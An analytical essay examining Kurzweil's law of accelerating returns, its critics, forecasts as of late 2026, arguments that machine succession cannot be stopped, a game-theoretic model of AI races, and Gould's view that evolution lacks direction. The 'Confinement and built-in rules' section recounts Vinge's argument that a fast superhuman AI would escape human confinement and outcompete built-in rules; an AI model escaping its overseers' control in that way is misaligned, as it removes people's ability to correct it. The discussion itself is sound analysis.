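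There are reasons to suspect that the apparent acceleration comes from how people choose which events to list. Kurzweil's list has separate entries for the telephone, the computer and the personal computer, all from about a century, while reptiles and mammals get one entry each. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that people and history books may give equal space to longer and longer stretches of time as they go further back. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would get as much room as the period between four and eight. Important events would then seem to speed up toward the present for people in any century.

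Some of the crowding is surely real. The world had at least twenty times as many people in 2000 as it had 2,000 years earlier. If each person was equally likely to make a major invention, inventions would have come at least twenty times as often, even if none had made the next one easier. Kurzweil could fairly reply that better farming helped the population grow, so there was some feedback. But this feedback differs from the kind in his law, and it can't explain the pace of events before there were people.

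In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, Kevin Drum noted that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. He extended the line to 2005, when inventions as important as the computer should have been arriving about once a week. Kelly went further in *The Technium*, his online book, writing that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and that it would have pointed to a singularity in Franklin's own time.

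Kurzweil told Drum that the line on such a chart can't be extended into the future, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present has no room for future dates. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) repeated this to Kelly and added that the charts were meant only to show past acceleration. He was right about the mathematics, but it also means that the chart can't support any date for the Singularity. Nor does his reply answer Kelly's objection, since Franklin's chart would have shown past acceleration just as well.

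The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of events from the history of life. Kurzweil's list follows the ancestors of humans, from mammals to primates, apes and the genus *Homo*. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), Myers pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions, and asked whether cows were also on course to the Singularity. Even-toed hoofed mammals appeared roughly 55 million years ago, the cattle family about 20 million, domestic cattle about 10,000, and the first pedigree registers about 200. The time from each event to the next is a large share of the earlier event's age, so these events also fall near Kurzweil's line. A biologist could make such a list for any living species by working backward from it through ever larger groups.

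The public argument between Kurzweil and Myers was about the brain. Kurzweil had predicted that within two decades scientists would understand the brain well enough to copy its basic principles, and he complained that Myers had reported the forecast as one decade. Myers (2010) answered in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the number of years made no difference, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any date beyond a "vague mantra" about exponential growth.

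### Modis and the S-curve

To answer the charge that he had hand-picked his events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists by different people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The combined points formed a thicker line with the same slope. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected most of this material and grouped 302 events into 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the internet.

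Modis had a low opinion of his own data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he explained that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, so he supplied them. One came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Because he averaged the dates within each group, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears about 11 million years too late. Modis still used the same 28 milestones in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024).

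He also had to turn milestones into a measure of change. He assumed that all milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone soon followed by another must therefore have brought more change. As a result, any list whose milestones get closer together toward the present shows accelerating change, whether or not change actually accelerated.

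Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, made the most careful attempt to show that the pattern is real. Andrey Korotayev, who studies very long-run trends in history, calculated the number of milestones per year on Modis's list and found that a simple formula fits it almost perfectly:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

Such a curve is a hyperbola, which, unlike an exponential, reaches infinity on a definite date, here 2029. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had not noticed this in his own chart. Korotayev then fitted a list that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled in Moscow from entirely different sources, without knowing of Modis's work. The two lists share few events between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans, yet Panov's gave nearly the same formula, with a date of 2027. Korotayev concluded that both lists reflect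 a real regularity in the planet's history.

Korotayev's formula has a simpler explanation. If each event on a list is twice as old as the next, every gap is half the age of the event before it, and the number of events per year is 2 divided by that age. This is the same formula, except that Korotayev counts back from 2029 and the list-makers counted back from about 2000. On Modis's list, each milestone is on average about 2.2 times as old as the next. Modis and Panov worked independently, but both looked back from the end of the twentieth century. Their lists would be expected to agree whether the pattern is real or both men simply remembered more events from the recent past.

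Korotayev found further support in a 1960 article by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who had fitted the same kind of curve to nearly 2,000 years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has a little over eight billion people. Population stopped following the curve in the early 1970s, as birth rates fell. Even a very close fit to past data can therefore fail as a forecast. Korotayev expected a slowdown in the years around 2029.

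Modis expected a slowdown too. He held that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and that what looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve:

X = M ÷ (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

X is the amount of growth at time t, M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the formula nearly matches the exponential M × e^(a(t − t₀)). When X reaches 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is 15% too high, a gap Modis considered large enough for anyone to tell the two curves apart. X can then grow only about sevenfold more. Modis knew that Kurzweil relied on chains of S-curves, but replied that the whole chain follows a larger S-curve.

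Applied to the milestones, the exponential curve predicted new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve predicted the next in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Writing in 2012, Modis saw no candidate for the milestone due in 2009 and took this as evidence for the S-curve. The exponential curve's predictions have clearly failed, although Kurzweil had never made them and put the Singularity at 2045. But if the spread of AI since 2022 counts as a milestone, it came about a decade earlier than the S-curve predicted.

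Modis's other ceilings have not held up well either. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. The biggest chips of 2012 had a few billion, and by 2022 some had 80 billion. He also used American oil production as a model example of an S-curve, well past its midpoint, but new drilling methods have since raised it to record highs. This fits Kurzweil's view of S-curves, in which a new method raises the ceiling of the old one. Modis was right that growth has limits, but he had no reliable way to tell where they are.

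Modis ended his 2012 chapter by raising the possibility that evolution only appears to accelerate, because people remember recent events better. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten and that people recognise most of them at once. The second point is weakened by an event from the same year as his chapter, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in the autumn of 2012. Researchers now often date the present era of AI from that result, but few people outside the field noticed it then.

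### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil's forecasts for computing power came fairly close. According to the publisher's description of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, reproduced on the page *book excerptise*, computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing ability by 2020. Kurzweil's four estimates of the power needed to imitate a brain ranged from 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, and he used the highest to be safe. In 2020 a machine that could do about 10^14 operations per second cost around $10,000, so $1,000 bought about 10^13, a tenth of his lowest estimate and a thousandth of his highest.

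At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein accepted much of Kurzweil's account of technological change but thought that he might have underestimated the brain by many orders of magnitude. Kurzweil replied that an error by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, and an error by a factor of a billion by only 26. A billion is about 30 doublings, so he was assuming that each doubling would take less than a year.

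Doublings since 2001 have taken somewhat longer than a year. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computers were gaining one million instructions per second (MIPS) per $1,000 every day. If that amounted to a doubling each year, $1,000 then bought about 365 MIPS. Reaching 10^13 operations per second by 2020 takes about 15 doublings in 19 years, or one every 15 months. The comparison is rough because the two figures count different kinds of operation. It fits continued exponential growth, but is no evidence that doubling times kept shrinking as they had between 1910 and 2001.

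The deadlines for the larger forecasts have not yet passed. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for computers with human-level intelligence. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. They surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of reasoning but don't yet match the best people in every field. Both forecasts may still fail, but they now look much more reasonable than they did to Rothstein in 2000.

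Kurzweil's detailed predictions have a more mixed record. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his work, he graded himself 86% correct, but some outside graders gave him much lower marks. Many of his predictions described both what a technology could do and how people would live with it, which leaves graders a lot of room to disagree.

Moravec made the most detailed forecasts of all. The four classes of robot in his timetable were to be successive generations of "universal" machines, which would do for physical work what personal computers do for information. Moravec gave each generation a computing speed and a new ability:

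| Years | Class | Speed in MIPS | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Reptile | 1,000 | Moves around and handles everyday objects, following fixed programs |
| 2010–2020 | Mammal | 30,000 | Learns from its own successes and failures |
| 2020–2030 | Primate | 1,000,000 | Simulates its surroundings and rehearses tasks before trying them |
| 2030–2040 | Human | 3,000,000 | Reasons, understands language and carries out general goals |

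Computer makers reached the first three speeds roughly on time, but robots developed more slowly than Moravec expected. He predicted that the first generation would spread from factories and offices into some homes, perhaps with a housecleaning program. By 2010 the household robots that sold in large numbers were vacuum cleaners. He thought the second generation might become the largest industry on Earth, but by 2020 no one was selling a robot that could learn its way around an ordinary kitchen and cook there. The third generation is not due until 2030. Engineers now train robots in simulation, as he foresaw, but a robot that watches a person do an unfamiliar job and then does it reliably in any home is not yet a common product.

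The abilities in the last row arrived earlier than Moravec predicted, and without the robots he expected to have them. In 2026 people give AI systems general goals in plain language, and the systems write programs to carry them out. Moravec knew that computers of the 1960s could already prove theorems, while robots of the 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and he did expect programs that reason to keep improving without robotics. But he thought the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from robotics, by adding abilities in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them. Instead, the most capable systems largely skipped the reptile, mammal and primate stages. They learned mainly from human writing, and so took a great deal from culture, as his theory of genetic takeover would suggest.

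### Forecasting computers and explaining evolution

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge based their forecast dates for machine intelligence mainly on trends in computing rather than the history of life. Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match the human retina, scaled that up to ten trillion for the whole brain, and asked when falling prices would make such a machine affordable. Kurzweil reached his dates in much the same way, and Vinge relied on the trend in computer hardware. Evidence that animal evolution had slowed since the dinosaurs would not change the positions of the 49 machines on Kurzweil's chart or weaken his reasons for choosing 2029.

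The causes of acceleration in computing and in evolution also differ. Kurzweil attributed the shrinking doubling times in computing to rising investment, since companies that earned money from computers spent part of it on better ones. Natural selection has no similar process by which a species' success speeds up the evolution of its descendants. DNA and animal body plans may have made later evolution faster, as Kurzweil held, but computer prices are not evidence of whether they did.

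Kurzweil's forecasting record therefore supports a narrower claim than his law. For about a century, engineers have replaced each exhausted way of computing with a better one, and the resulting machines can now do much of what he said they would. For the law to hold, living things in general must also have moved toward intelligence at a growing rate. Kurzweil followed only the branch of the tree of life that led to humans, but a biologist testing this claim would have to follow many branches forward from a common starting point, including the great majority that never produced a large brain.

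## The view that machine succession cannot be stopped

The futurists gave three reasons for thinking that people could not prevent machine succession. Vinge argued that competition would drive people to build intelligent machines even if they feared them. Kurzweil, who expected computers with human-level intelligence by 2029, treated technology as a continuation of evolution, which follows a law of its own. Kelly and Dyson argued that nobody is in charge of a system as large as modern technology, so nobody can halt it.

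### Vinge's argument from competition

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) considered how the Singularity might fail to happen before claiming that no one could prevent it. He described a workshop that the company Thinking Machines held in August 1992 on how to build a thinking machine. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge expected that engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement, so hardware would level off soon after 2000 (it did not), and people would have very powerful computers but no Singularity.

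Vinge was certain that people would build superhuman machines if it were possible: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He wrote that the work would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the result, because automation brings economic, military and even artistic advantages, and a ban would only hand them to someone else.

He also saw several possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers by themselves, large networks together with their users, people very closely linked to computers, and people whose brains biologists had improved. A ban on artificial intelligence would leave the other routes open, and few people would think of banning work on networks and interfaces because it looks so ordinary.

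This argument does not require anyone to want machine succession. Warning the builders therefore does not answer it, since they may already know about the danger.

### Confinement and built-in rules

Vinge doubted that people could control superhuman machines by confining them. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, thought that people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would feel like about 32 seconds to the captors. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time.

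This prisoner has an ordinary human mind that runs fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. He expected strong superhumanity to differ from a human mind as much as a human mind differs from a dog's. A dog that thought at high speed for a thousand years would still gain no human insight.

The captors' obvious defence is to run the machine slowly and pause it while they check each answer. But then they get results only as fast as they can check them, and a rival who skips the checks will pull ahead. Vinge similarly argued that any rules built into a machine's mind that were strict enough to work would make it less able than a machine without them, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous kind. His case against both confinement and built-in rules therefore depends heavily on competition.

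Vinge found the prospect frightening and admitted that he would rather it were a thousand years away than twenty. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought some outcomes might be worse than extinction. Superhuman minds might use minds of roughly human ability to run devices or process signals, and some of these lesser minds would be so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital.

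He still thought that people could set the initial conditions, and that small actions at that stage could have large effects. The best outcome he could hope for was that humans would become their own successors and treat kindly anyone who chose to stay as they were. He therefore wanted more research on intelligence amplification, meaning tools that make people more capable, and suggested letting teams of humans and programs enter chess tournaments. He had hoped to show that this route was clearly safer but conceded that he could not, because it might create a sinister elite and because humans carry a rivalry evolved over millions of years that a newly designed machine might lack.

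This concession fits badly with his argument about rules. If competition eliminates every rule that makes a machine less able, it should also eliminate gentle initial conditions that do the same. Only initial conditions that put their makers at no disadvantage would last. Intelligence amplification might qualify, because Vinge thought it an easier route to superhuman ability than pure AI. The history of chess suggests that this advantage can be temporary. In the early 2000s, teams of people and programs could beat the strongest programs playing alone, but programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little.

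### The race as a game

Vinge's conclusion depends on whether those who build powerful machines always do better than those who hold back. A simple game makes this condition exact. Two rival countries or companies, A and B, each decide whether to build such a machine. The table gives the payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
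| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. A does better to build in either case, and so does B. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it shows how two sensible rivals can bring about a result that neither wants. As Vinge warned, a law against building hurts B if B alone passes it, since B's payoff drops from 1 to 0.

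If building carries a penalty of 2, A gets 2 instead of 4 by building alone, and −1 instead of 1 when both build. Holding back is now better whatever B does, by 3 to 2 if B holds back and by 0 to −1 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both hold back and get 3 each. In the original game, building gave a player exactly 1 more than holding back, so any penalty above 1 would have been enough.

Vinge called the Singularity "an inevitable consequence of humans' natural competitiveness" and of what technology makes possible. But competitiveness leads to it only under certain payoffs, and courts, taxes and treaties can change those payoffs without making rivals any less competitive.

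Fear also changes the payoffs. Suppose there is no penalty, but the machine brings a danger that lowers both rivals' payoffs by 2, whoever builds it. If B builds, A faces the danger anyway and still gains 1 by building. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by building. Each rival does best by doing what the other does, so the result depends on what they expect of each other. Vinge was right that deadly fear may not be enough to stop a race. But two rivals who both fear the machine could stop, even with no penalty in place, if each could reliably check that the other was holding back.

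Repetition can also help. If the original game is played every year, each rival can threaten to build every year after the other first builds. A rival who builds first then gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in each later year. Holding back is rational as long as each year's payoff counts at least a third as much as the previous year's. But the threat is useless if the first builder gains such a lead that there is no next round, and Vinge expected events to move about that fast.

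### When penalties are feasible

A penalty deters only those who think they might be caught. If inspectors catch half of all builders, a builder facing a penalty of 2 loses 1 on average, which just cancels the gain from building. If they catch one builder in ten, the penalty must be above 10 to outweigh that gain. Penalties therefore work best when building is hard to hide, for instance because it takes thousands of specialised chips, a large supply of electricity and years of work by people who might talk.

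They also work better when few rivals can build. If each of five rivals independently has a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 95%. With a hundred rivals, it is 37%.

Penalties become less effective as computing gets cheaper. If computing per dollar doubles every 15 months, roughly its pace between 2001 and 2020, the computing power that costs $1 billion today will cost about $15,000 in twenty years. A rule that at first had to cover only a few governments and large companies would then have to cover small businesses too. Penalties might delay machine succession by decades without preventing it, though delaying it is also a way of influencing its course.

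Penalties can fail if the prize is large enough. If being the only one to build brought 100 instead of 4, the penalty would have to exceed 97 to deter a side that expected its rival to hold back. A country that expected permanent military superiority might value the prize that highly, and if it won, no one could punish it. No court can act against the strongest countries the way governments can fine or close a company that breaks the law, so other countries would have to use sanctions or force, which would also hurt them.

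De Garis expected the punishment to be a war between opponents of building, whom he called Terrans, and supporters, whom he called Cosmists. He thought it might kill billions of people. He still sided with the Cosmists because he valued the machines for their own sake, not just as a way to get ahead of a rival. For a builder with those values, the payoff for building could be far above 4, and a penalty that would stop an ordinary company might have no effect.

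### Technology as a law of nature

Kurzweil's law suggests that machine succession is inevitable for a reason other than rivalry. If evolution has been accelerating for billions of years, through mass extinctions and changes of climate, and technology continues the same process, then a treaty to stop it seems like only another temporary disturbance. His data on computing give this view some support, because computing per dollar kept growing through two world wars and the Great Depression.

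But every computer in those figures was built because someone decided to pay for it, and war gave governments reasons to pay. Dyson recounted that in the summer of 1951 scientists from Los Alamos ran a thermonuclear calculation day and night for about 60 days on the Princeton computer that Barricelli later used. Kurzweil himself said the doubling time later shortened because investment rose, and people decided to make those investments too.

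A law that summarises past choices cannot show that choices have no effect. The number of weddings in a country usually changes little from year to year, so a statistician can forecast the next year's fairly well. Each couple still decides whether to marry, and the forecast will fail if enough of them decide differently. Von Foerster's curve for world population failed in a similar way once people began having fewer children.

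Kurzweil could reply that people will keep choosing to build better computers because the rewards are so great. That may well be true, but his argument would then be about incentives, like Vinge's, and would depend on rewards that people can change.

A process can be part of evolution and still be within human control. Natural selection shaped the smallpox virus, which killed people for many centuries, but vaccination ended its spread in 1977.

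*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* criticizes the view of history behind the law. It argues that Kurzweil sees the universe as an acorn growing into an oak, and that nobody can test this view because nobody can stand outside history to see the whole of it. The objection applies to the idea that history has a purpose, which Kurzweil could drop while keeping his account of feedback. The paper makes a more damaging point about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a different decision by Kennedy or Khrushchev could have led to a nuclear war that destroyed much of the industry that went on to make computers. No sensible person would choose to stop machine succession that way, but the example shows that its arrival has depended on people's decisions.

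### Kelly and Dyson on control from below

Kelly asked what allows a complicated thing to change. He wrote in *Out of Control* that a tadpole can become a frog, but a jumbo jet cannot grow six inches longer without crippling itself. He concluded that adaptive systems must consist of many loosely connected parts, with no central point from which anyone could direct them.

He used this argument against *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that modeled the future of the world economy on a computer. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote it, imagined humanity stepping back, seeing its global problems and restructuring the system. Kelly replied that the Earth has no outside platform from which to do this and no control dial inside it. He thought people could prod or herd an economy or a culture, and at best coordinate it from within.

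Elsewhere in *Out of Control*, Kelly described automation as "a one-way shift from human control to automatic control". Self-regulating machines had first given people better control of energy, then of materials, and he expected control of information to follow. People would have lost these benefits if they had insisted on keeping all control themselves. He considered "letting go, with dignity" the chief psychological task of the twenty-first century.

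Much of this is advice, which people could reject by keeping control and forgoing the benefits. Even those who let go can still set limits, since Kelly's own summary of *Out of Control* calls for instilling guidelines in the machines. Kelly also cited the historian Otto Mayr's view that Enlightenment engineers could have built some kind of self-regulating steam power with the technology they had. Kelly thought they did not because they were unable to let go of their creations. If he was right, this attitude delayed automatic control, though nobody had adopted it for that purpose.

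Dyson (2000) came to a similar view through the history of software. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, he told an audience at Wake Forest University that artificial intelligence would evolve, and that no engineer would program the whole of it. By his count, the digital world amounted to about 5,000 bytes in the early 1950s. Computers were useful for designing hydrogen bombs and later for business, so people built more of them. Successful programs attracted money, which paid for more programs, so the whole system can keep growing without anyone intending it.

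Dyson told Salon that the arrival of many-celled organisms had been "the end of freedom" for single cells, and that humans were now at the same stage. Cells became parts of larger bodies without any cell deciding that they should. But the comparison leaves out the abilities needed to steer such a change, because people, unlike cells, can foresee it and make agreements about it.

The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, admired Dyson's history more than his argument. He pointed out that Dyson put his thesis about collective intelligence into brief reflections at the ends of chapters, with few links to the evidence in those chapters. This is not enough to support the claim that machine succession is inevitable. Dyson's examples show that software can spread without a planner, but most do not compare what happens under different rules.

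### Rules without a planner

Barricelli changed how clusters of numbers evolved in his computer without designing any of them. His limit on how often parasites could reproduce let the clusters survive. In a passage that Dyson quoted, Barricelli added that a dangerous parasite might now develop into something harmless or useful.

Kelly could object that Barricelli stood outside his ring of 512 cells, whereas everyone who makes rules for technology is inside the system. But people inside a system can also make rules that work. Nobody plans all the journeys that Swedish drivers make, yet they switched from the left side of the road to the right one morning in September 1967 because parliament had changed the law.

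Kelly allowed for some steering. In *Out of Control* he followed "No one is in charge" with "We are all steering." In *Embrace the Swarm*, from a 1998 book, he wrote that networks need a minimum of governance from the top, which governments provide in society and technical standards among machines.

Kelly went further in The Technium's *The Bottom is Not Enough*, using Wikipedia as his main example. He had not expected an encyclopedia without professional editors to work, and its success shocked him. When he looked more closely, he found an elite at its center. When vandals kept damaging articles, co-founder Jimmy Wales banned them on the advice of experienced volunteers instead of trying to perfect an automatic rule. Kelly thought that evolution could produce good results without such help but would take far too long. In his view, only a little control from the top is needed, much as a body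 needs only traces of a vitamin.

Kelly wrote in *Still Out of Control* (The Technium, 2021, updated May 2026) that he regretted his book's title because the book was "not about losing control". He now considers neural networks the prime example of the systems he had in mind. They fit his description because no engineer sets each of the billions of connection strengths in a large network. But people decide whether to train a network, what data to use and whether to release it, and a law can apply to each of those decisions.

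Dyson had another reason to avoid claims of inevitability. "You cannot predict a branching process," he told his audience at Wake Forest. This makes steering difficult, because people may not know which rule will have the effect they want, a problem Vinge also saw in his comparison with an avalanche. The unpredictability is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is certain the process will end in machine succession. Dyson opposed halting whole fields of research over the risk of misuse, citing the seventeenth-century bishop John Wilkins's observation that every art and science is open to abuse. But he hoped society would learn to tell the good uses from the bad.

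## The biologists who denied that evolution has a direction

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns requires evolution to drive living things toward intelligence. By the time he published it in 1999, some biologists had argued for decades that natural selection does not do this. The American biologist George Williams based his argument on the theory of selection, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould based his on fossils and statistics. The philosopher Michael Ruse studied how the idea of progress had entered biology.

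### Selection and local conditions

In the early 1960s, many biologists explained an animal's traits by their benefit to the species. Williams attacked this habit in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). In *George Christopher Williams* (2011), Stearns credits him with changing how biologists think about selection by emphasising that it acts much more effectively on genes and individuals than on groups or species.

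On this view, a gene spreads if it leaves more copies under present conditions. A slightly larger brain has to help its owner enough now to make up for the extra food it needs, and any use that descendants might find for it in ten million years makes no difference. So the theory does not require later organisms to be better or cleverer than earlier ones.

Selection can also make organisms simpler. *Full House* (Gould, 1996) gave the example of *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives on crabs. The adult is a shapeless bag of reproductive tissue with roots that drain food from the crab's blood. It has lost the legs an ordinary barnacle waves through the water, because it doesn't need them. Gould admitted the example is less simple than it looks, since the larva goes through several elaborate stages before it settles on a crab.

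Williams also doubted that genetic information could go on accumulating. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, a blog post of 2007. Selection adds some information to the genes in each generation, and copying errors destroy some. The more information the genes hold, the more there is for errors to damage, so losses rise until they equal gains. If selection adds a fixed amount per generation and errors destroy a fixed fraction of the total, the total levels off at

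information = amount added ÷ fraction destroyed

If selection adds 1 unit of meaningful genetic information in the time that errors destroy 0.01% of the total, the limit is 10,000 units, however long evolution continues. Williams suggested that all organisms above the level of the simpler invertebrates may have held about the same amount since the Cambrian period, which would mean that a person has no more of it than a fish.

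This argument would rule out endless growth in what genes can store, but it has little bearing on intelligence, since two animals could use the same amount of information to build very different brains. Moravec could even have welcomed it, because full genes would be one more reason for new information to accumulate in culture.

Darwin wavered on whether evolution leads to progress. *Full House* recounts that he wrote himself a note, "Never say higher or lower", and told a colleague in 1872 that no innate tendency to progress exists. Yet near the end of *On the Origin of Species* he predicted that bodies and minds would "progress towards perfection" because living things compete with each other. A plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, but this kind of struggle gives evolution no lasting direction because climates change back and forth. When two hungry dogs compete for food,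 however, running faster or thinking better could help in almost any climate. Darwin pictured nature as a surface packed with wedges, where a new species can get in only by forcing another out. In such a crowded world, the winners might improve in general ways.

Gould replied that the world has not stayed full of species. The extinction of 250 million years ago killed about 95% of marine invertebrate species, and he thought that each such disaster should undo any earlier progress. That conclusion goes too far, because animals with eyes and brains survived every great extinction, so competition never had to start again from nothing.

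### Replaying the history of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989) Gould asked what would happen if someone could rewind the history of life and let it run again. His evidence came from the Burgess Shale in British Columbia, which preserves sea animals from about 508 million years ago in fine detail. Gould believed that these animals had a wider range of basic body plans than those in today's oceans. Most of the plans soon disappeared, and he saw nothing that would have let an observer at the time predict which ones would last. One of the survivors seemed to be related to *Pikaia*, a small swimming creature that he took for an early relative of the vertebrates, and he reasoned that there would be no fish or people if its kind had died out.

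Later research weakened part of Gould's argument. Palaeontologists had first reconstructed *Hallucigenia*, one of the strangest of the animals, upside down, and it turned out to be a relative of living velvet worms. Several others also proved to belong to known groups, so fewer body plans vanished than Gould supposed. The reclassification doesn't settle whether the survivors were lucky.

In *Challenges to Neo-Darwinism* (1984), a lecture he gave at Cambridge, Gould pointed out that mammals and dinosaurs appeared at about the same time, and that most mammals stayed about the size of mice for 100 million years. Mammals did not outcompete the dinosaurs, which showed no sign of giving way until an asteroid or comet struck the Earth. Mammals may have survived the impact simply because they were small, since no large land animal lived through it. Gould concluded that without the impact, consciousness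 would not have evolved on Earth.

The example shows that human ancestry depended on an accident, but not that intelligence would never have evolved otherwise. Gould observed that dinosaurs were not evolving toward consciousness, but an observer 70 million years ago would not have thought that mouse-sized mammals were either. Some other lineage might have produced intelligent animals later. Gould thought that the vast majority of replays of evolution would never produce them, and the biologist Ernst Mayr was similarly pessimistic in a debate with Carl Sagan about life on other planets. But evolution on Earth has run only once, so no one can count how often it would lead to intelligence.

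Monthly Review's *Stephen Jay Gould's Critique of Progress* (2011) contrasts Gould's view with the old assumption that the present had to turn out as it did. Kurzweil's account of the past comes close to that assumption. Gould's argument has less force against Kurzweil's forecasts, because even if human evolution was very improbable, it has already happened, and the odds against it don't affect what people will build next.

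### A trend that nothing drives

In *Evolutionary Progress*, a 1988 collection edited by Matthew Nitecki, Gould called progress a noxious idea that no one could test. He wanted biologists to study measurable direction instead, such as a change in the number of parts a body has. According to TalkOrigins, others have objected that different measures can give different results. Still, once biologists agree on a measure, they can ask what causes any trend they find. The trend may be driven, meaning that most lineages are pushed the same way, or passive, which can happen when lineages start at a lower limit and change at random.

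To show how a passive trend works, *Full House* describes a drunk leaving a bar. The wall of the bar is on one side and the gutter is 30 feet away on the other. He staggers five feet at a time, toward either with equal chance. When he hits the wall, he stays there until a stagger takes him away. He has no preference for the gutter, but he always ends up in it, after 42 staggers on average, because the wall stops him from going any farther the other way.

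The same reasoning applies to complexity. Suppose that many lineages start at a floor, height 0, which stands for the simplest possible living thing. At each step a lineage moves up or down by one with equal chance, except that at the floor it can only move up. After many steps

average height ≈ √(2 × number of steps ÷ π)

which gives these results:

| | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
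| Average height | about 8 | about 80 |
| Commonest height | 2 | 2 |
| Share of lineages at height 10 or below | 73% | 9% |
| Highest of 1,000 lineages, typically | over 30 | over 300 |

The average rises tenfold and the record about as much, though no lineage was ever more likely to rise than fall, except at the floor. Someone who followed only the record-holder would see a steady climb and might look for a force behind it. *Where is the Progress?*, a review of Gould's book, makes the same point using incomes. If everyone starts near the lowest possible income and then gains or loses at random, average income grows without anything favouring growth.

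Gould had fossil evidence for this pattern in planktonic forams, single-celled sea creatures with shells. They diversified three times, twice after mass extinctions, and textbooks reported that they grew larger each time. Palaeontologists treated this as a model case of Cope's rule, the tendency of lineages to increase in size, and looked for the advantages of being large. Gould plotted 377 species by their size when they first appeared. Each time, the first species were small, and many later ones stayed small while the range spread upward. A passive trend would produce this result, although the plot alone can't exclude a slight push toward large size as well.

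Gould knew how to test for a push toward complexity. A lineage that begins well above the minimum complexity for life can become either simpler or more complex, so a biologist can count which change is more common among its descendants. The few studies available in 1996, including McShea's measurements of backbones, had found no bias toward greater complexity. Gould was willing to bet on a slight bias toward simplicity, because so many species are parasites and parasites often become simpler.

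He added that the most complex organisms could become more complex even then. If a lineage above the floor has a 60% chance of moving down at each step, the average settles at about 2.5 steps above the floor. But the maximum rises from about 18 among 1,000 lineages to about 35 among a million, only because there are more lineages.

The model also conflicts with Kurzweil's law in a way that Gould didn't discuss. Taking a hundred times as many steps raises average complexity only tenfold, so the average rises more and more slowly. Maximum complexity can rise at a steady pace if lineages multiply at a steady rate, but for it to speed up, the steps would have to become larger or more frequent. Either Gould's model leaves something out, or complexity hasn't accelerated for billions of years and Kurzweil needs another explanation for the crowding of events on his chart.

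*The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* objects that Gould denied natural selection its role and claimed that organisms merely "wander" into complexity. This partly misreads him. Gould accepted that selection shapes most adaptations and that each step may have a cause. A colder climate favours one change and a new parasite another. He meant that these causes don't consistently favour complexity, so over a long period the steps look random, as traffic accidents do even though each has a cause. The objection would be right if selection favoured complexity more often than it worked against it, which only measurements can show.

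### Bacteria

Most accounts of evolution as progress move from bacteria to fish to mammals to people, and stop mentioning each group once the next appears. Gould objected that bacteria never went away. They appear in rocks about 3.5 billion years old and had the planet to themselves for roughly half the time since then. Animals appeared about 580 million years ago, five-sixths of the way through the history of life. In *Full House* he therefore called every age, including the present, the "Age of Bacteria".

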